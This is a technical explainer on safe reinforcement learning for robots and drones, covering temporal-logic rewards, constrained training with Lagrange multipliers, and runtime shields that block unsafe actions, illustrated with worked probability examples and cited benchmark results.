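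A policy's average reward in this scheme never exceeds its probability of satisfying the requirement, and a nearly optimal average implies a nearly optimal probability. But the machine has to find the loops without a model, so its state must record which transitions it has seen so far. A product with 40 possible transitions has 2⁴⁰ possible records, or about a trillion. If the engineer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, the machine can be about as small as the automaton.

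The paper also gives a learning algorithm that solves a sequence of discounted problems with discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, … With probability 1, every policy it produces after some point is optimal. The algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that point, so this guarantee is consistent with the result about samples.

Finite-sample bounds are possible under added assumptions. If an engineer knows that p is at least 1%, 161 presses of one button are enough for 90% confidence at the gate. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that requires such a lower limit on all transition probabilities, and another that requires knowing how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behavior. A third algorithm only reports, after a given time, how far its policy may be from the best one, and this bound can be an uninformative 100 percentage points.

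Another option is to learn a different objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, a later paper by Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), proves that PAC guarantees exist whenever a long enough initial part of a run determines its score to any desired accuracy. This covers discounted reward machines and the scheme with two discount factors, as long as the factors are fixed. An agent can therefore learn a nearly optimal policy for r = 0.01 from a limited number of samples. In the building with the sticky door, that policy would attempt the repair.

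### Graded rewards

Automaton rewards are also sparse. An untrained robot may wander for a long time before it completes its first round, and it learns nothing from the reward until then. Potential-based reward terms defined on the automaton states can help, as in the shaping experiments with RECREG.

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) makes the labels gradual instead. A robot close to A counts as partly in A, so the automaton can be partly in several states at once. The reward then changes smoothly with the robot's actions, and the agent can use derivatives computed by the simulator to find which changes to its actions increase the reward. The gradual reward differs from the original by at most a bound that the designer can adjust. On simulated robots, the method achieved up to twice the return of methods with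 ordinary labels.

Requirements in signal temporal logic (STL) are built from inequalities about measured quantities and can include deadlines, such as "within 30 steps". Each run gets a robustness score, which measures how far the run is from violating the requirement, or how badly it violates it. For "always stay below 6 meters", the score is the smallest value of 6 − x during the run, where x is the position in meters. For "eventually get below 6 meters", it is the largest value of 6 − x. For two requirements joined by "and", it is the lower of their scores.

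The robustness score causes two problems as a reward. First, it depends on the past, whereas most RL algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state. A robot that once came within 0.2 meters of the limit can never score above 0.2 in that run, so two robots in the same position can have different scores. Second, a high average score doesn't imply a high probability of success. A policy that scores 0.1 in every run always satisfies the requirement, while one that scores 1.5 in 60% of runs and −0.5 in the rest averages 0.7 but violates the requirement 40% of the time.

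Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai address both problems in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (August 2026). They translate the formula into an automaton with clocks and use its state as memory. Whenever an event starts a deadline, the machine adds a clock to a list. The reward comes from accepting states, as in the schemes for LTL, so training aims for a high probability of satisfying the formula. Simulated measurement noise provides the grading. At the edge of a target region, for example, the machine treats the robot as inside with probability 0.5, and this probability rises as the robot moves further in.

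The method was tested on cart-pole and four simulated robot arms or hands. In the harder of two tasks, a position has to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps each time, and always stay between −6 and 6. After 400,000 training steps, the policies satisfied this requirement in all or nearly all test runs. Agents that were rewarded with the robustness score and given either up to 500 past measurements or a network with its own memory did much worse. The method satisfied the requirement about as often without grading, so grading mainly increased the safety margin.

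Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with a return of exactly 1 satisfies its requirement with probability 1. However, this return requires the full reward at every step from the start, which no policy can achieve in the tested tasks because the agent first has to reach two regions. The experiments also set both discount factors to 0.99, which is not the combination that makes the return approach the satisfaction probability. In addition, the list holds only 50 clocks, and the agent loses reward if a requirement needs more.

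### The policy that training returns

Even a perfect translation only ensures that the optimal policy is as likely as possible to satisfy the requirement, and that probability may still be too low. If the loose wire blocked the only way between A and B, the best policy would succeed with probability 0.8, below the required 0.95.

The trained policy may also be worse than the optimal one, and its return doesn't show how much worse. With r = 0.1, a robot that always breaks down after ten rounds can have a return of up to 0.65, although it never satisfies the requirement. The machine for long-run averages does give a valid lower bound, but no finite test can measure an average over an infinite run.

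Test runs can support a bound on the failure probability over a limited time. Bozkurt and colleagues evaluated their STL policies on 100 episodes of up to 500 steps. If all 100 succeeded, the usual calculation would give a failure probability of at most 3% per episode with 95% confidence. Their published curves are less informative because a filter keeps the best of several neighboring evaluations before averaging.

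A sound bound requires a model and a separate check of the finished policy, and this check can reuse the automaton. A model checker can build the Markov chain that the policy induces on the product MDP, with the policy's memory included in the state, and compute the probability that a run contains infinitely many accepting steps. For the patrol, this probability is 1 if the trained robot takes the detour and 0.8 if it attempts the repair, regardless of the reward used in training.

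## Can training keep a failure probability under a set limit?

In constrained training, the designer sets a limit on the failure probability, such as 5%, and the training program searches for a penalty that meets it. The search is needed because no fixed penalty corresponds to a 5% failure probability.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

In a constrained MDP, where safety has its own cost signal with a budget d, the task is to

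maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the expected return of policy π and C(π) is its expected total cost. For the two-route robot, each fall again costs 1 and d is 0.05, so C(π) is the failure probability.

Most methods combine both quantities in the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where the weight λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. While λ stays the same, λd is a constant, so maximizing L amounts to ordinary training with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. A primal-dual method alternates between two steps:

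1. Train the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Run the policy, estimate C(π), and change λ to max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

The second step raises the multiplier when the policy exceeds its budget and lowers it when the policy stays below it. PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline, uses PPO for the first step.

The robot's best permitted policy takes the short route with probability 4/9. Its failure probability is 4/9 · 10% + 5/9 · 1% = 5%, and its return is about 8.39. The multiplier settles around 12.2, the penalty at which both routes are equally good. At that value, the Lagrangian is 9.0 − 12.2 · 0.05 = 8.39 for the short route and 7.9 + 12.2 · 0.04 = 8.39 for the long one. This match with the best permitted return holds for constrained MDPs in general, so finding the right multiplier is comparatively easy, but getting from the multiplier to the policy is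 difficult.

### Why the policy swings

As with a fixed penalty of 12.2, nothing in the training objective favors mixing the routes in the right proportion. A learner that always takes the better route never mixes them at all. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 10. For 24 rounds the robot takes the short route and λ rises by 0.5 each time. Then a cycle begins:

| Round | Multiplier | Better route | Failure probability | Change in multiplier |
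|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.0 | Short | 10% | +0.5 |
| 26 | 12.5 | Long | 1% | −0.4 |
| 27 | 12.1 | Short | 10% | +0.5 |
| 28 | 12.6 | Long | 1% | −0.4 |
| 29 | 12.2 | Short | 10% | +0.5 |
| 30 | 12.7 | Long | 1% | −0.4 |
| 31 | 12.3 | Long | 1% | −0.4 |
| 32 | 11.9 | Short | 10% | +0.5 |
| 33 | 12.4 | Long | 1% | −0.4 |

After round 33 the multiplier is back at 12.0. The robot takes the short route in four of the nine rounds, so its average failure probability over the cycle is exactly 5%. But no single round produces a policy with that risk, and an engineer who stops training after a random round in the cycle has a 4/9 chance of deploying a policy that fails 10% of the time.

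*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in an environment with no randomness. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. It can solve the task by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability. With fixed weights on the regions, however, the optimal policy either stays in one required region forever or visits the third region as often as it can. The right policy is optimal only when all the weights are equal, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

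One solution is for the robot to pick one of the stored policies from the cycle at random before each run, so that it falls in 5% of runs on average. With neural networks, this means storing every version, because averaging the networks' weights does not average their behavior.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the multiplier λ part of the state. They train one network to learn the best behavior for each value of λ, and they keep updating λ after deployment. For the robot, a fall would raise λ by 0.95η and a run without a fall would lower it by 0.05η, so 19 successful runs cancel out one fall. They prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1 and that the reward is close to the best possible, provided some policy meets the requirements with some margin and the estimates have no systematic error. This limits the share of runs that fail over a long period,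 but the risk on the next run can still be 10%.

A policy may also need to take into account how much of its budget has been used in the current run. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) describe two paths that cross inside a hazardous area. Each path stays within the budget, but a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing can exceed it. They add the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy can choose different actions at the crossing depending on how much is left. They also begin training with a small budget and gradually raise it to the intended one, which can reduce violations during training.

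Neural policies also swing because they take time to learn from a new penalty. In an experiment by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the multiplier passed its threshold after about 382,000 runs, but the policy did not change until about 8,000 runs later. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, so it overshot.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that acts as soon as the cost exceeds the budget. The total weight on cost becomes

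λ + αw · max(0, C(π) − d),

where the designer chooses α, and w is small if slight changes to the network have a large effect on the cost. This makes overshooting less likely. In a navigation task called PointGoal, their method needed 3.1 training epochs of 20,000 steps on average to get back within the budget, and PPO-Lagrangian needed 7.1. It also had fewer violations, 66 against 112. In a similar task, PointButton, it recovered faster too but had more violations, 104 against 83.

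### From a cost budget to a probability limit

In tasks where a run can contain many unsafe steps, a policy can meet its budget and still be unsafe in every run. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) raise this objection to using constrained MDPs where safety is critical. Many benchmarks set the budget at 25. If each step in a hazard adds 1 to the total, a policy that spends 25 steps there in every run meets this budget with a failure probability of 100%.

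A budget on the expected total cost keeps the failure probability at or below the same number if every unsafe step has a cost of at least 1 and costs are not discounted. But such a budget can be stricter than necessary, which lowers the return.

Suppose a shortcut through a forbidden zone earns 3 extra points and takes 20 steps. A robot with a 5% limit on the probability of entering the zone can use the shortcut in 5% of its runs, for an average gain of 0.15 points. A limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per run on average allows the shortcut in only 0.25% of runs, for an average gain of 0.0075 points.

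Chen and colleagues prove a general bound on this loss. In a run of N steps, a policy with a failure probability of at most δ has an expected count of at most δN unsafe steps. It therefore cannot earn more than the best policy with a budget of δN. Raising the budget from δ to δN gains at most

λ · δ(N − 1),

where λ is the multiplier for the smaller budget, or roughly the reward gained per extra unsafe step allowed. In the example, λ is 3/20 = 0.15. For runs of 100 steps, the bound on the loss is 0.74 points, and the actual loss is 0.14. The two are equal if an unsafe run is unsafe at every step.

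Discounting weakens the guarantee. The loop then enforces a limit on a discounted sum, as *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a failure, so a budget of 0.05 can hide a failure probability of about 14%. More generally, a failure by step T has a weight of at least γᵀ, so a budget of d limits the failure probability up to that step to d/γᵀ:

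| Step T | Failure probability that a budget of 0.05 allows | Budget that guarantees 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 0.018 |
| 200 | 37% | 0.0067 |
| 300 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.0000022 |

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved this kind of guarantee in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), but it holds only up to the chosen step. They also point out that it requires a policy safe enough to meet the smaller budget. For a limit of 5% over 100 steps with γ = 0.99, their theorem assumes that some policy has at most a 0.018% probability of ever failing.

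Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by training on the failure probability itself. They derive a formula for how this probability changes with the network's weights, so a primal-dual method can use the probability in place of the expected cost. However, each run then gives only one yes-or-no safety result, which can make learning slow.

### Limiting every update

A multiplier rises only after a policy has exceeded its budget. Mestres and colleagues, in their November 2026 paper, instead restrict each change to the policy, using a method called robust safe gradient flow. Let V be the amount by which the current policy exceeds its limit, so V is negative if the policy is within it. The program first works out the change to the weights that ordinary training would make. It then looks for the closest change ξ that satisfies

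αV + g · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

and adds hξ to the weights, where h is the step size. The vector g holds the derivatives of V with respect to the weights, so g · ξ predicts how V will change. The last term is a safety margin, since the prediction becomes less accurate for larger changes. The designer chooses α and β.

If the estimates are exact and h is small enough, each update satisfies

new V ≤ (1 − αh) · old V.

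Suppose the limit is 5% and αh is 0.1. A policy with a failure probability of 3% is two percentage points below the limit, and one update can use up at most a tenth of that margin, raising the probability to at most 3.2%. The next update can raise it to at most 3.38%, and no number of updates can take it past 5%. A policy that starts at 10% must get down to 9.5% or lower after one update, 9.05% or lower after two, and so on.

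In practice, the program has to estimate V and g from test runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that a policy that starts within its limit then exceeds it by at most

b + ε + (√n · b′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh))

during training. The bound holds with high probability, which decreases with each further update. Here ε is the sampling error, n is the number of weights, and L limits how quickly g can change. The other two quantities are biases, or systematic errors: b in the estimate of V, and b′ in each component of g. If the policy starts above the limit, its excess shrinks toward this margin.

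More test runs reduce ε but not the biases. PPO and similar algorithms reduce noise by allowing some bias. Even a tiny bias can matter because of the factor √n, which is 400 for a network with 160,000 weights. A designer who knew the margin could subtract it from the limit to guarantee the original requirement with high probability, but finding the margin requires usable bounds on b and b′.

### A humanoid and a drone

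The experiments used a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. The team trained all policies in simulation, then ran them on the real machines without further training. The program checked whether each ordinary PPO update satisfied the safety inequality and replaced only those that did not.

When walking, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 meters high, limit its tilt, and keep its balance point within the area covered by its feet. When squatting, it had to keep its base above 0.4 meters, and when crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 meters. In all three tasks, policies trained with the new method violated the limits much less often than policies trained with plain PPO. For squatting, the new method was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian and about as good at the task. A fixed penalty worked about as well, but only with the right weight, which varied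 greatly between tasks.

The drone had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds, while some obstacles drifted at random and others approached it. It had to stay at least 0.1 meters from obstacles and from the edge of the arena. Plain PPO, trained with penalties for coming too close, broke these limits more often than the new method, and larger penalties made its training unstable. On the real drone, the policy trained with the new method avoided the obstacles.

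These results support the method as a training technique, but the policies do not carry the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues list several assumptions that the experiments did not meet:

- The program used fewer test runs per update than the theorem requires.
- The step sizes were larger than the convergence theorem allows.
- There are no tight bounds on the biases, which come from learned value estimates, repeated PPO steps and a simplified treatment of discounting.
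- The height limit for crawling became stricter during training, while the theorem assumes a fixed limit.

The first gap is very large. The squatting network has more than 160,000 weights. If every component of the estimated g lies between −1 and 1, keeping the sampling error within 0.01 with 99% confidence over 1,000 updates would require about 80 billion runs per update, but the experiment used 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each.

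The settings used in the humanoid experiments, α = 0.00002 and β = 1, also make the bound uninformative. Even with no bias, a sampling error of 0.01 gives a margin of at least 2.5, more than a hundred times the cost budget of about 0.02. According to the paper itself, its guarantees are loose compared with the safety the policies achieved.

The paper's theory covers limits on the failure probability, but its experiments used a cumulative cost because training on the probability tended to stall. The paper proves that a limit on this cost implies a limit on the probability, though discounting makes it looser than intended. Over 100 steps with γ = 0.99, an intended limit of 5% becomes 8.6%. For the humanoid, with 500-step episodes and an intended limit of 10%, the same formula gives 299%, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

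### How often constrained methods exceed their budgets

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven constrained methods and plain PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every method for 500 million steps with ten random seeds and a budget of 25. The table gives the share of tasks in which the final policies had an average cost below the budget:

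| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| PPO with costs subtracted from the reward | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO-PID, with a smoother multiplier update | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| PPO-Sauté, with the remaining budget in the state | 38% | 25% | 12% |
| P3O, with a penalty that grows after violations | 62% | 75% | 75% |
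| FOCOPS, with restricted updates | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| CRPO, alternating between reward and cost | 75% | 62% | 38% |

An adjustable multiplier was clearly better than subtracting the costs directly, especially at the harder levels. But PPO-Lagrangian achieved the best return within the budget in only two of the 24 cases, while P3O did so in eight. The final costs also don't show violations during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods on a task where a humanoid has to run below a speed limit. All four ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it earlier, and P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself.

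*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also adds the budget to the state, and its method stayed within the cost limit throughout its benchmark tasks, with returns that matched or beat those of the other methods. The poor result for PPO-Sauté therefore does not rule out this approach.

Results vary between benchmarks. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian ended above the cost budget of 25 in four of nine tasks, though three of those costs were between 25 and 27. Their own method stayed below the budget in all nine. In a simulated racing task from *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), every run of FOCOPS, P3O and CUP exceeded the same budget at the middle level of difficulty, with average costs from 45 to 133. Each run had only a million training steps, and no policy completed a stage of the route, so longer training might have helped.

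These comparisons all use average costs, which give little information about how many episodes exceed the budget. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts those episodes separately. In the HalfCheetah running task, a multiplier-based method had a lower average cost than the paper's own method, Safe AD, but exceeded the budget in more episodes (15.8% against 12.3%). With a four-legged robot, the multiplier-based method exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes and Safe AD in 36%. The average excess over all episodes was about 2.2 for both, because the multiplier-based method's violations were about twice as large.

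## What does blocking unsafe actions guarantee that rewards do not?

A shield checks every action at runtime, so unlike a penalty or a constraint, it protects even an untrained policy. If the limit on the failure probability is zero, a shield can enforce it without ever interfering with a safe policy, but doing both is impossible in general for a limit such as 5%.

### The classical shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a safety requirement and a model of the outcomes each action can have. The model contains no probabilities. A program treats it as a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome for the agent:

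1. Mark all unsafe states as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states qualify.

The unmarked states form the winning region. Each has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie inside the region, and the shield allows exactly those actions.

In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-liter hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 liters per second, users draw up to 1 liter per second, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. If the valve opened at 94 liters, the tank could gain 6 liters before the valve could close. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 liters. The agent's task is to save energy, but the model can leave out the heater because it doesn't affect safety.

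A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Before the choice, it gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which some versions of PPO accept as input. After the choice, it replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one. Replacement also works for a finished policy that has no information about the shield. During training, however, the reward could be credited to either the agent's original action or the replacement. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the replacement, since it produced the reward.

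Alshiekh and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, a system that starts in the winning region never reaches an unsafe state, because every allowed action keeps it in the region and at least one such action always exists. Second, the shield blocks an action only if, according to the model, the environment could then force a violation, so a policy already safe in every possible case runs unchanged.

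Könighofer and colleagues tested such a shield on a delivery drone that had to avoid buildings and a second drone. They modeled the second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided, even during training. An unshielded agent penalized for collisions eventually learned to avoid them and earned about as much reward, but took many times longer.

### When every action carries some risk

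The two-route robot can fall on either route, so the fork is a dangerous state and has no allowed action. Allowing only the actions with the lowest failure probability would let the robot move, but it would always take the long route. This rules out the best policy within the 5% limit, which takes the short route with probability 4/9.

The δ-shield, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), is less strict. It allows an action a if

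δ · risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any available action,

where risk(a) is the failure probability if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. It allows the short route if δ · 0.10 ≤ 0.01, so δ must be at most 0.1. Above that value the robot fails in 1% of runs, and at or below it the robot can fail in up to 10%. No value of δ corresponds to 5%. The comparison also breaks down when a risk-free action exists, because any δ above 0 then blocks every other action, however small its risk.

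Könighofer and colleagues instead compare each action's risk with the limit itself. For the robot, a limit of 5% blocks the short route. But in longer tasks, several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. In their example, an agent makes four choices between action A, which has no risk, and action B, which fails with probability 10%. The limit is also 10%. At every step, taking B once and then only A carries a 10% risk, so the shield allows B each time. An agent that always takes B fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%.

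They accept this drawback because the alternative would forbid an action over risks the agent has already survived. A limit on the failure probability of whole runs has to count those risks too.

### Why no shield can have both guarantees

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that the classical guarantees cannot both hold when safety is defined by a probability limit. It defines a shield as a rule that takes the run's history and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice to carry out.

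The counterexample amounts to a robot that enters room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and a risky exit that always leads to a fall. The robot's overall probability of falling must not exceed 50%.

| Policy | Exit in room 1 | Exit in room 2 | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Risky | Safe | 50% |
| B | Safe | Risky | 50% |
| C | Risky | Risky | 100% |

A shield that never changes a safe policy must allow A's risky exit in room 1. Policy C proposes the same exit after the same history, so the shield receives the same input and must allow it too. The same argument applies to B and C in room 2. The shield therefore lets C run unchanged, and C fails every time. To prevent this, a shield must block a risky exit in one of the rooms, which interferes with A or B.

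For a limit of 5%, the same proof works if each risky exit leads to a fall with probability 10%. A similar example exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 100%. The limit applies to all possible runs together, but the shield observes only one. This is not a problem when the limit is zero, because any risky exit then violates it, whatever the robot would do in the other room.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

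Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep one of the two guarantees and weaken the other. Their optimistic shield allows a choice if the total failure probability is within the limit, counting the risk taken so far and assuming the agent makes the safest choices everywhere else. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let an unsafe one through because it allows both risky exits. For safety, it guarantees only that the choices along any single path are consistent with some safe policy.

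The pessimistic shield's calculations assume that the agent makes the riskiest choices everywhere else. The shield makes every policy safe, but in the example it blocks both risky exits. It gives a weaker guarantee about when it interferes, which is only if the agent's choices so far are also consistent with some unsafe policy.

Suppose a robot can take two shortcuts, one after the other, and must then cross a bridge. Each shortcut and the bridge carry a 10% risk of a fall, and the limit on the total risk is 20%. The robot proposes to take the first shortcut with probability 0.5. The optimistic shield allows this because it assumes the safest choices afterwards, which bring the total risk to 14.5%. The pessimistic shield blocks it because the riskiest choices would bring the total to 23%. The robot with two routes makes only one decision, so the shields don't need to assume anything about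 other decisions, and both allow it to take the short route with probability up to 4/9.

Every policy that a saturated shield allows is safe, and the shield cannot allow any more policies without losing that guarantee. In the two-room example, one saturated shield allows the risky exit only in room 1, and another only in room 2. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes a complete one. They approach one step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions and going through a log of the agent's choices. They add a choice if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order of the choices matters, because allowing the risky exit in room 1 uses up the margin for allowing it in room 2.

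The program can also build the shield while the agent runs, but it must wait until the end of each episode to update the shield. If it updated the shield after every step, it would allow the risky exit in whichever room the robot had entered, and the robot could fall in every run.

The experiments covered a corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. The table shows the results at a 5% limit for agents that ignored safety. The first number is the failure probability, and the number in parentheses is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio.

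| Task | No shield | Safest actions only | Additive δ-shield | Built from a log | Built while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 5.0% (85%) | 4.7% (84%) |
| Drone, smaller | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 0.1% (21%) | 5.0% (26%) | 4.9% (25%) |
| Drone, larger | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 0% (16%) | 5.0% (26%) | 5.0% (25%) |

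The additive δ-shield blocked nothing in the power-management task and was almost as strict as the classical shield in the others. The pessimistic shield was also overly strict, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the additive δ-shield. The constructed shields kept to the limit everywhere, but with a 5% limit they allowed only slightly more choices than the strictest shield. The difference was much larger with a 20% limit, where the shield built from a log allowed 74% of choices in the larger drone task, compared with 16% for the strictest shield.

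In models with at most 87,000 states, most of the constructed shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 recorded steps. Shields that ignored the history were often much stricter, but they did at least as well in the power-management task.

### A risk budget in the state

The impossibility proof depends on the shield having no information about what the agent would do in the other room. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make that plan part of the agent's action. Each state comes with a budget q, the highest failure probability permitted from there. Along with each action, the agent chooses a budget for every possible next state. The shield enforces two rules:

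- The average of the next budgets, weighted by their probabilities, must be at most q.
- No budget may be lower than the lowest achievable failure probability from its state.

In the two-room example, the robot starts with a budget of 50%. If it assigns 100% to room 1 and 0% to room 2, the shield allows the risky exit only in room 1. It can also swap the two budgets, so policies A and B are both available. Policy C is unavailable because it would need 100% in both rooms.

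At the fork, the robot has a budget of 5%. The short route needs a budget of 10% and the long route 1%, so the probability x of taking the short route must satisfy

0.10x + 0.01(1 − x) ≤ 0.05,

which gives x ≤ 4/9. The best permitted policy is therefore available. A training algorithm that adjusts a multiplier would swing between the two routes, but the shield keeps the failure probability at or below 5% from the first run.

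Budgets also account for risks the agent has already survived. In the task with four choices, taking B requires 0.1 · 1 + 0.9q′ ≤ 0.1, where q′ is the budget for the rest of the run. This leaves q′ = 0, so the agent can take B only once.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under the shield, every policy that chooses its actions and budgets from the current state and budget stays within the limit. If the lowest achievable failure probabilities are exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all safe policies. In practice, interval iteration gives upper bounds on these probabilities, and the shield remains safe with them. If some policy meets the limit with a margin, the lost return shrinks to zero as the bounds tighten.

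The method requires the transition probabilities that affect safety, but not the rest of the model. In a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, the safety model leaves out the coins and still has more than 100,000 states. Shielded PPO stayed within its limits, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%, throughout training in every test environment. PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), another constrained method, also seemed to learn the constraints but earned less reward. Shielded PPO learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO in most tasks, and much more slowly in two where the direct path led through lava.

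*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the need for exact probabilities. It estimates ranges for them from samples and requires safety under the worst values in those ranges, so its guarantee holds with high confidence. The return rises as more samples narrow the ranges. The paper proves that its shield admits every policy that is safe under those worst values and no others. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only shields that receive nothing beyond the history and the proposed choice. A shield that also receives the agent's budgets can admit all safe policies and no unsafe ones.

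### Shields that learn the risk

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, use a similar budget without any model of the environment. ProSh trains a backup critic, a network that estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. If the agent's proposed choice would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that looks safest. Suppose the robot always proposes the short route, each fall costs 1, and the critic is exact. Without discounting, the shield replaces the proposal with the long route with probability

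(0.10 − 0.05) / (0.10 − 0.01) = 5/9,

which again gives the best permitted policy.

If the critic's estimates are off by up to Δ, the expected discounted cost can exceed the budget by at most

2Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a critic error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2, 40 times the robot's budget of 0.05. Keeping the excess within 0.01 would require a critic error of at most 0.00005 for every state and action, and no test run can confirm that. The limit also applies to a discounted cost, so later failures count less. The proof that shielding does not exclude the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

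ProSh did better in practice than the bound suggests. It was tested on six simulated robot tasks. It stayed within its cost limit throughout training in the two running tasks, and after a few early steps in the two tasks of driving in circles. In the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, ProSh sometimes exceeded the limit and earned less reward than CPO and FOCOPS. PPO-Sauté was safer in those two tasks but earned almost no reward.

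A shield can also check a whole sequence of actions, called an option, instead of a single action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate the probability that an option will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and task performance was about the same. However, the method still relies on a learned estimate of each option's safety.

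### Recovery with learned dynamics

For systems with continuous states, a shield can check whether the agent could still return to safety after the proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with a simple backup controller and a region that this controller never leaves. While the agent trains, a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, learns how the system moves.

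Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and the backup controller then took over for N steps. For each step, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the state with high probability. If every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the backup region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. So after any allowed action, the backup controller should be able to return the system safely to the backup region.

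Each check may be wrong with a small probability, and these probabilities add up over a run. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, the bound on the failure probability over 1,000 steps is 10%. The proof also needs smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated model and predictions that are close to a normal distribution. The engineer has to provide the backup controller and its region, and the run has to start in that region.

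The table gives the average return at the end of training for four of the ten tests, with the probability of staying safe in parentheses.

| Task | Recovery shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with a target speed | 31 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 91 (100%) | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Navigation, harder obstacle | 23 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

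The shield allowed no violations in any of the ten tests once the model was well calibrated, but some occurred early in training. In one test, Hopper, a one-legged robot is supposed to hop forward. The backup region was too small to let the learned policy act, so the shield overrode it at every step, and the backup controller earned the whole return by keeping the robot upright.

### Models, rewards and removing the shield

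Most shields with proven guarantees require someone to build a safety model. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can prevent the system from entering a state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a camera has recognized the obstacle. Existing methods can handle models with billions of states, though realistic environments may need far more. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns the model during training, which reduces the manual work but makes safety depend on the quality of the model's estimates.

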